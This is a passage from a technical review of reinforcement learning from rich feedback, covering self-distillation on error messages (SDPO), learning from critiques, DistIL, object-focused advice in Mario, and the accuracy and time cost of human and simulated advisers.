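Mistakes in following advice can also limit how well the final policy performs. In two of the robot's mazes, ordinary reinforcement learning failed at first but succeeded almost every time after a million units, while the coached policy stopped improving earlier.

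### A failed program and its error message

A language model doesn't need a separate stage to learn to follow advice, because it can already read. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) presented in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, uses this ability. The model answers a question x, and the program collects feedback f, such as an error message. It then shows the same model the question and the feedback, and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. The loss is

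L = Σ KL( π(next token | x, answer so far) ‖ π(next token | x, f, answer so far) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Training holds the second set fixed, so the model without the feedback moves towards the model with it.

Suppose the model has to write a function that calculates the average of a list. It writes a single line that returns the sum divided by the length. A test with an empty list fails with the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". At the start of that line, the probabilities might be:

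| Next token | Without the message | With the message | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 90% | 30% | −1.10 |
| if | 5% | 60% | +2.48 |
| Anything else | 5% | 10% | +0.69 |

Each advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. Training makes "if" more likely at this point, so the model learns to check for an empty list before dividing. The function's name gets an advantage close to zero because the error message barely changes its probability. GRPO would give every token in the failed program the same negative advantage, or an advantage of zero if the other attempts had failed too.

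Nobody has to write a corrected program. In a real example, the model had to write code that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and it received the comment "Don't include n." The comment changed the model's probabilities mainly where the code set the end of the range.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. It still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the advantages over each program, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback and not just from assigning it to particular tokens.

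If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the feedback included that solution as well as the error messages. At an earlier point in training, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the feedback reduced accuracy to 44.5%, because it made the model more likely to repeat itself.

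SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for small models, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Given the error "division by zero", such a model may fail to identify what to change, so training on its altered probabilities improves it little.

### Critiques from a larger model

An error message is available whenever a program runs, but most writing has no compiler. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used written critiques and tested whether a model could learn from them to give a better first answer. The model answers a question x₀, reads a critique and writes a second answer y₁. One of their two methods trains the model to give y₁ directly in reply to the original question:

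change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y₁|x₀), with A = R(y₁) − average reward of the first answers

This has the same form as COACH's update, with the improvement in reward in place of the person's feedback. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight are correct after the critiques. Each revised answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the program instead subtracted the average reward of the revised answers, as GRPO does, every advantage would be zero, even though the critiques had corrected every wrong answer.

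The other method trains the model to predict the critique itself, by adding the loss −log p(critique | question, answer). Predicting reasons had given mixed results for the off-road robot, where a separate output predicted them. Here, the same network writes the critiques and the answers, and learning to find faults improved its answers:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with critiques to read | Learning the second answer | Predicting the critique |
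|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on one set of problems | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, from 1 to 10 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

All scores are for first answers, without a critique. In the second column, the model read critiques during training but learned only from rewards. This hardly improved its first answers in reasoning and mathematics, except in the matrix puzzles, and it slightly lowered the score for stories. The new methods had much larger effects on puzzles than on mathematics, where the test problems differed more from those in training.

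Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The method that learns from second answers then did worse. But the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion. A critic that can solve the puzzle may reveal part of the solution, so the results combine the benefit of critiques with that of a much stronger teacher.

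### When a better teacher lowers the reward

Both SDPO and the method that learns from second answers use the model with feedback as a teacher for the model without it. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that SDPO's loss can make the student worse even when the teacher is better. Their example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two rows show one training step of size 0.2, calculated with their formulas for small steps:

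| | Excellent answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.275 |
| Teacher | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.325 |
| Student after a step with SDPO's loss | 7.6% | 32.1% | 60.3% | 0.236 |
| Student after a step with DistIL | 10% | 37% | 53% | 0.285 |

SDPO's loss compares the logarithms of the probabilities. The student assigns the mediocre answer nine times the probability that the teacher does, so this answer dominates the update. Its probability falls sharply, and most of the lost probability shifts to the bad answer because the student had assigned so little to the excellent one.

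DistIL, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, uses cross-entropy instead:

L = − Σ π_teacher(a) · log π_student(a), summed over the possible next tokens a at every point in the student's answer

A small step then moves each of the student's probabilities a fixed fraction η of the way to the teacher's, which changes the average reward by η times the difference between the teacher's reward and the student's. In the example, the change is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The guarantee holds if the step is small, the texts that the student produces are treated as fixed, and the student can move in the teacher's direction.

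Agrawal and colleagues also found a problem with crediting each token separately. If a model chooses an unsuitable algorithm in the first line of a program, the error message may change the token probabilities only many lines later. SDPO corrects those later lines but not the choice that led to them. DistIL adds a term that makes a token less likely if the error message greatly changes the probabilities of the tokens after it.

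The three-answer example shows what can happen with SDPO, but in practice SDPO usually improved its models. On the LiveCodeBench problems, DistIL solved 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. DistIL's lead over SDPO was larger on science questions, where the model's own correct answers served as feedback. After five hours of training, the average over four subjects was 76.1% for DistIL, 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. With a different starting model, the averages were 71.9%, 68.8% and 62.7%, although SDPO was ahead in materials science.

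The mathematics experiment shows most clearly what text can add to a score. Agrawal and colleagues chose 738 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 512 attempts. GRPO had no successes to learn from, so it left the model unchanged. With written solutions as feedback, DistIL raised the model's average score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.3% to 55.3%. With SDPO, the model scored 49.6%, slightly below its starting score. Training the model to copy the solutions reduced its score to 43.1%.

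### Who wrote the feedback

Although these methods could all use advice from people, their main experiments mostly didn't:

| Study | Feedback in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Watkins and colleagues | A scripted coach, with people only in a small additional test |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Test results, error messages and the model's own correct answers |
| Song and colleagues | Critiques from a larger language model |
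| Agrawal and colleagues | Test results, error messages, the model's own correct answers and reference solutions |

An error message reliably shows what went wrong when the program ran, though it may not explain why. Critiques from a language model can be wrong, but they are always available and can follow a fixed format. A person may write a vague comment such as "I don't like the tone", object to a correct step, or ask for something that other users don't want.

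Bad critiques could make the student worse, because the guarantee for DistIL assumes that the feedback makes the teacher at least as good as the student. Suppose a misleading critique lowers the teacher's average reward in the three-answer example to 0.2, below the student's 0.275. By the same formula, a step of size 0.2 would lower the student's reward by 0.015, and further steps in that direction would lower it more.

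## How well can people give richer advice, and what does it cost them?

DistIL's guarantee fails when a critique is misleading, so it matters how often people give bad advice. Few of the experiments described so far measured this, because a program or another model usually gave the advice. The studies that observed people are mostly small and use simple tasks.

### Telling Mario to jump

Someone explaining the video game Mario says "jump on enemies" without mentioning how far away the enemy should be. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) built a method around such sentences in *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. Object-focused advice links an object to an action, and the agent learns for itself where the advice works.

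The agent keeps separate Q-values for each kind of object, and its state includes the object's position relative to Mario. In each position, it follows the advice a set number of times while updating its Q-values, for instance the first 25 times it sees a coin to its upper right. It then relies on the Q-values alone. One agent that was advised to jump right near Goombas, a type of enemy, learned that this works when the Goomba is to the right at a medium distance, but not when it is directly overhead.

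People can also warn against actions. The program gives each advised action a temporary value of 2,000 and each action warned against −2,000, then adds up each action's values across all the objects in view. Suppose someone advises moving right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against moving right for enemies. When a coin and an enemy are both in view, moving right scores 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 and jumping right scores 2,000, so Mario jumps right. Without the warning, the two actions would tie at 2,000.

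In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), five people gave advice, and the researchers trained one agent for each of them. After 400 rounds, the agent with the best advice fell into 16% of the chasms it met, compared with 34% for an agent without advice. The 16% is the best of five results, so it doesn't show what a typical adviser achieves. The other participants also tried to give their best advice, but some of the resulting policies were mediocre or bad.

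One researcher wrote deliberately hostile advice, such as standing still while an enemy approaches. The agent given this advice also ended up falling into 34% of the chasms, so it had recovered fully. Mediocre advice could be harder to unlearn, because following it leads to positive Q-values that few other actions beat, whereas following hostile advice quickly leads to negative ones that make almost any other action look better. Warnings roughly doubled the reward for some objects, although the researchers hadn't specifically asked for any.

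### What the advisers left out

The participants explained the game three times: in their own words, by completing the sentence "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action", and by filling in a survey that listed the objects and actions. Chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, but nobody gave advice about them in their own words. Three people mentioned them when completing the sentence, and all five did in the survey. The survey also produced too much advice, because people filled in every object, including some they had never encountered in the game.

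Giving people a sentence to complete raised the number of usable statements from 19 to 27, but almost all of them now said "jump", and jumping straight up eventually loses the level. Krening and colleagues think people concentrated so hard on the format that they had little attention left for the content. But everyone did the three tasks in the same order, so boredom with explaining the game again could also have contributed.

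People also based their advice on their own assumptions about the learner. The participant with the most video game experience gave the fewest details and assumed the agent already knew which actions it could take. The least experienced participant named the exact keys to press but sometimes got them wrong, even when the verbal explanation was right. Several people recommended tunnels to secret levels, which this version of the game didn't have. Some didn't say whether "enemies" included flying shells.

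A program then sorted the sentences into advice and warnings by their tone. It mistook "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" for a warning because the sentence sounds negative. At first it correctly classified 56% of the free explanations and 50% of the prompted ones. Splitting negative sentences into clauses and judging each clause raised this to 83% and 86%. The agents learned only from the survey, which needed no such interpretation, so these errors didn't affect their scores.

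### Suggesting an action or judging it

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of advice. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning helped an agent in Mountain Car. Ten judged whether the agent's last action was right or wrong, and ten suggested its next action, left or right. All of them heard the best strategy beforehand and had half a second to respond at each step.

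The suggestions were about twice as accurate as the judgements. Bignold and colleagues think the main cause was delay. The correct direction usually stays the same for several steps, so a suggestion of "right" that arrives one step late is still correct. But a late "wrong" can apply to a different action, because an untrained agent chooses almost at random. Algorithms such as TAMER correct for reaction time, so the gap might be smaller with them. The students could also turn the strategy they had heard directly into a suggestion, whereas judging required them to notice what the agent did as well.

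The students who made suggestions also responded at nearly twice the share of steps, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time in groups this small. Sixty-six percent of the judgements were positive, which Bignold and colleagues interpret as a bias towards praise. That figure alone doesn't establish a bias, because unbiased judgements would be just as positive if the agent was right two-thirds of the time.

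### Six kinds of feedback from one program

Larger comparisons of feedback types rely on simulation. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description here is a number that rates a group of similar states and actions. The ten tasks included simulated walking, driving and moving an object with a robot arm.

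With 10,000 pieces of advice of each type, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked better in a swimming task. Descriptions also held up better than ratings and ordinary comparisons when errors were added. But the program formed the groups by automatic clustering and calculated each description from the true average reward. A person would have to look at a cluster of joint angles and speeds and assign it a number. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult and call for human studies.

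Combining all six types of advice matched the best single type in one running task but did no better than their average in a walking task. The agents' scores had little to do with how closely the learned reward matched the true one. In the humanoid walking task, for example, the reward learned from demonstrations correlated weakly with the true reward, but the agent still performed almost as well as the expert.

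The best type of feedback can also depend on how much is available. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), demonstrations were especially informative when each feedback type was limited to five queries. One demonstration rules out many possible rewards, while pressing an emergency stop adds only one constraint. With unlimited data, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations because they can rank all possible behaviours.

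### What an explanation costs in minutes

Equal numbers of queries don't take equal time. The clearest timings come from text classification, in *ER-Test* (2022). The researchers had 178 crowd workers annotate 200 sentences from film reviews, with three workers for each sentence. Some decided whether the review was positive or negative, some received the answer and highlighted the words that supported it, and some did both:

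| Task | Average time per sentence | Sentences per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 141 seconds | 26 |
| Explanation only, with the label given | 110 seconds | 33 |
| Label and explanation | 263 seconds | 14 |

An explanation therefore added 87% to the time for a label. At that rate, explained labels save time only if they reduce the number of labels needed by more than 47%. EXPAND's 35% reduction wouldn't be enough. But Guan and colleagues' human trainers gave only 16% fewer labels when they also marked objects, because software did most of the marking. The time an explanation takes depends heavily on the tool that collects it.

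*ER-Test* also compared how much a classifier learned from explanations and from new labels for the same amount of human time, starting from 1,000 labelled sentences. On reviews from other sources, 30 minutes of explanations, enough for about 16 sentences, helped about as much as 24 hours of new labels, or 615 sentences. This somewhat overstates the advantage of explanations, since small numbers of new labels made the classifier slightly worse, perhaps because the new workers judged reviews differently from the original annotators.

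A harder test required the classifier to classify both a review and a slightly altered version correctly. It succeeded on 72% of reviews at the start and 73% after 24 hours of explanations. After 48 hours of work, it reached 77% with new labels and 79% with new labels plus explanations. Explaining existing examples worked best when little time was available, but there were only 1,000 sentences to explain, which would take about 31 hours.

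A better interface can also reduce the time people need to give useful advice. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) showed people a map of the agent's states and let them label whole regions at once. In simple simulated movement tasks, this produced much better agents than labelling comparisons one at a time, for the same amount of human time. Selecting a region of 500 states adds 500 labels but takes only one judgement.

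Time alone doesn't measure effort, so *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes measuring mental load as well as time per query. *Asking Smarter Questions* did this with a standard workload questionnaire. Its 12 participants found the work easier when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. They also reported less workload than people who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study by Merker and colleagues, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, though these were different people in a different experiment. The earlier study found generally low workload and no clear explanation for the differences between conditions, perhaps because nobody was under time pressure.

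People may find long sessions harder. Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a learner kept asking its teachers questions. Some teachers said they had begun to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching.

### How often people are wrong, and how to allow for it

People who compared clips of Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) chose the wrong clip 5% to 10% of the time. Agents trained on their choices did worse than agents trained on a program's choices. When the researchers added random errors to the program's answers at the same rate, the agents' performance fell little in most games but a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Random mistakes therefore explain only part of why people's choices produced worse agents.

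A learner can allow for a person's errors if it can estimate how reliable that person is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes how to measure this reliability for each type of feedback. Participants saw how many points each coloured tile on a grid was worth. For each of five such reward functions, they gave five demonstrations under time pressure and five comparisons. Since the program has the true reward, it can estimate β, the reliability parameter in the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner can then give more weight to the type of feedback the person gives more reliably.

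This calibration measures how well people apply a reward that someone else wrote, not how consistently they would express their own wishes. A low β also models mistakes as random, which doesn't fit an adviser who always forgets the chasms.

People can also disagree without any of them being wrong. If half the passengers want a car to overtake a cyclist at once and half want it to wait, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices gives both actions the same reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives such mixed preferences as a likely reason why its algorithms may struggle with labels from a crowd. The method is designed for a single annotator, and its main tests used perfect simulated labels.

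### Trainers that are programs

According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most earlier work on learning from preferences used a scripted teacher, a program that prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward. This makes experiments easy to run and repeat. But the program's preferences always match the experiment's measure of success, because both come from the same reward. The program also judges every clip without getting bored, and it never uses a word that the system can't ground. Krening and Feigh, in *Newtonian Action Advice*, object that tests with simulated feedback usually measure how fast the agent learns and ignore how frustrating it is to teach.

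*B-Pref* (2021) makes the scripted teacher less perfect. Its teacher can skip clips in which little happens, give a wrong answer with a fixed probability, or pay more attention to the end of a clip. In the last case, the probability of preferring clip 1 is

P = exp(β · S₁) / (exp(β · S₁) + exp(β · S₂)), with S = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ · rₜ

where H is the length of the clip, rₜ the reward at step t, and γ a discount that shrinks the weight of earlier steps. Suppose clip 1 has rewards of 4, 0 and 0, and clip 2 has 0, 0 and 2. With γ and β both at 1, the teacher prefers clip 1 with a probability of 88%. With γ at 0.5, S₁ falls to 1 while S₂ stays at 2, and the probability drops to 27%.

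*RIME* (2024) uses the same family of teachers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) generates 100 of them for each task, with different settings. All 100 derive their answers from the true reward, so a learner can recover it by averaging out their errors. If three teachers each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but that rises to 10% if they all make the same mistakes on the same clips. The Mario players are closer to the second case because they all left out the chasms.

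The table shows who gave the advice for some of the main methods in this reference, and how the experiments counted its cost:

| Method | Who gave the advice | Human advisers | Unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | People | 9 in Tetris, 19 in Mountain Car | Games or episodes |
| COACH, on a robot | One of its inventors | 1 | Minutes per behaviour |
| Object-focused advice | People | 5 | Actions linked to objects |
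| EXPAND | Mainly a simulated trainer | 3 | Labels with boxes |
| GazeAct | People | 20 | Demonstrations with gaze |
| LICORICE | The games' own data, or GPT-4o | None | Labelled states |
| Relative Behavioral Attributes | A simulated trainer | None | Answers per target behaviour |
| Pragmatic Feature Preferences | A simulated trainer, then people | 36 | Comparisons |
| Feature Expansive Reward Learning | An expert, then other people | 1 expert, 12 others | Feature traces |
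| PRESCA | A simulated trainer | None | Questions and boxes |
| Reward model with ten concepts | GPT-4o | None | Comparisons on one concept |
| SDPO | Tests, error messages and the model's own answers | None | Generated answers |
| Learning from written critiques | A larger language model | None | Critiques |

Six of the 13 methods had no human advisers, and the largest group in the other studies had 36 people, split between three types of query. Relative Behavioral Attributes, for example, needed four answers instead of the 162 needed with another type of query, but a program gave the answers in place of a person. People may take longer to give one kind of answer than the other.

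### When a model is the adviser

A scripted teacher's advice follows a known reward. A language model's advice depends on its training and a developer's instructions, and the person who will live with the robot may have had no part in either. *PrefCLM* combines the preferences of several language-model advisers and lets users adjust the result through interaction. Using several advisers helps less if they make the same mistakes, as copies of one model are likely to do.

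When a question has a factual answer, researchers can check the model's answer, as they did with GPT-4o's labels for Boxing and Pong, most of which were wrong. They can also compare predicted gaze with real gaze, as in GazeAct. Whether a robot's walk is soft enough is a matter of judgment, so an audit has to compare the model's answers with those of several people and record where they disagree.

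Many projects will combine the two and have people correct a model's labels. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) timed this for ambiguous videos over 180 sessions. When AI filled in the labels beforehand, the average time fell from 190 to 146 seconds (23%), and 72% of the annotators worked faster. The time saved doesn't show whether people reached their own judgement sooner or accepted the AI's label. Suppose six of ten people would call a walk soft and four would not. If the AI suggests "soft" and two of the four accept it, the recorded split is eight to two, and a reward model trained on those labels will treat the AI's suggestion as agreement among people.
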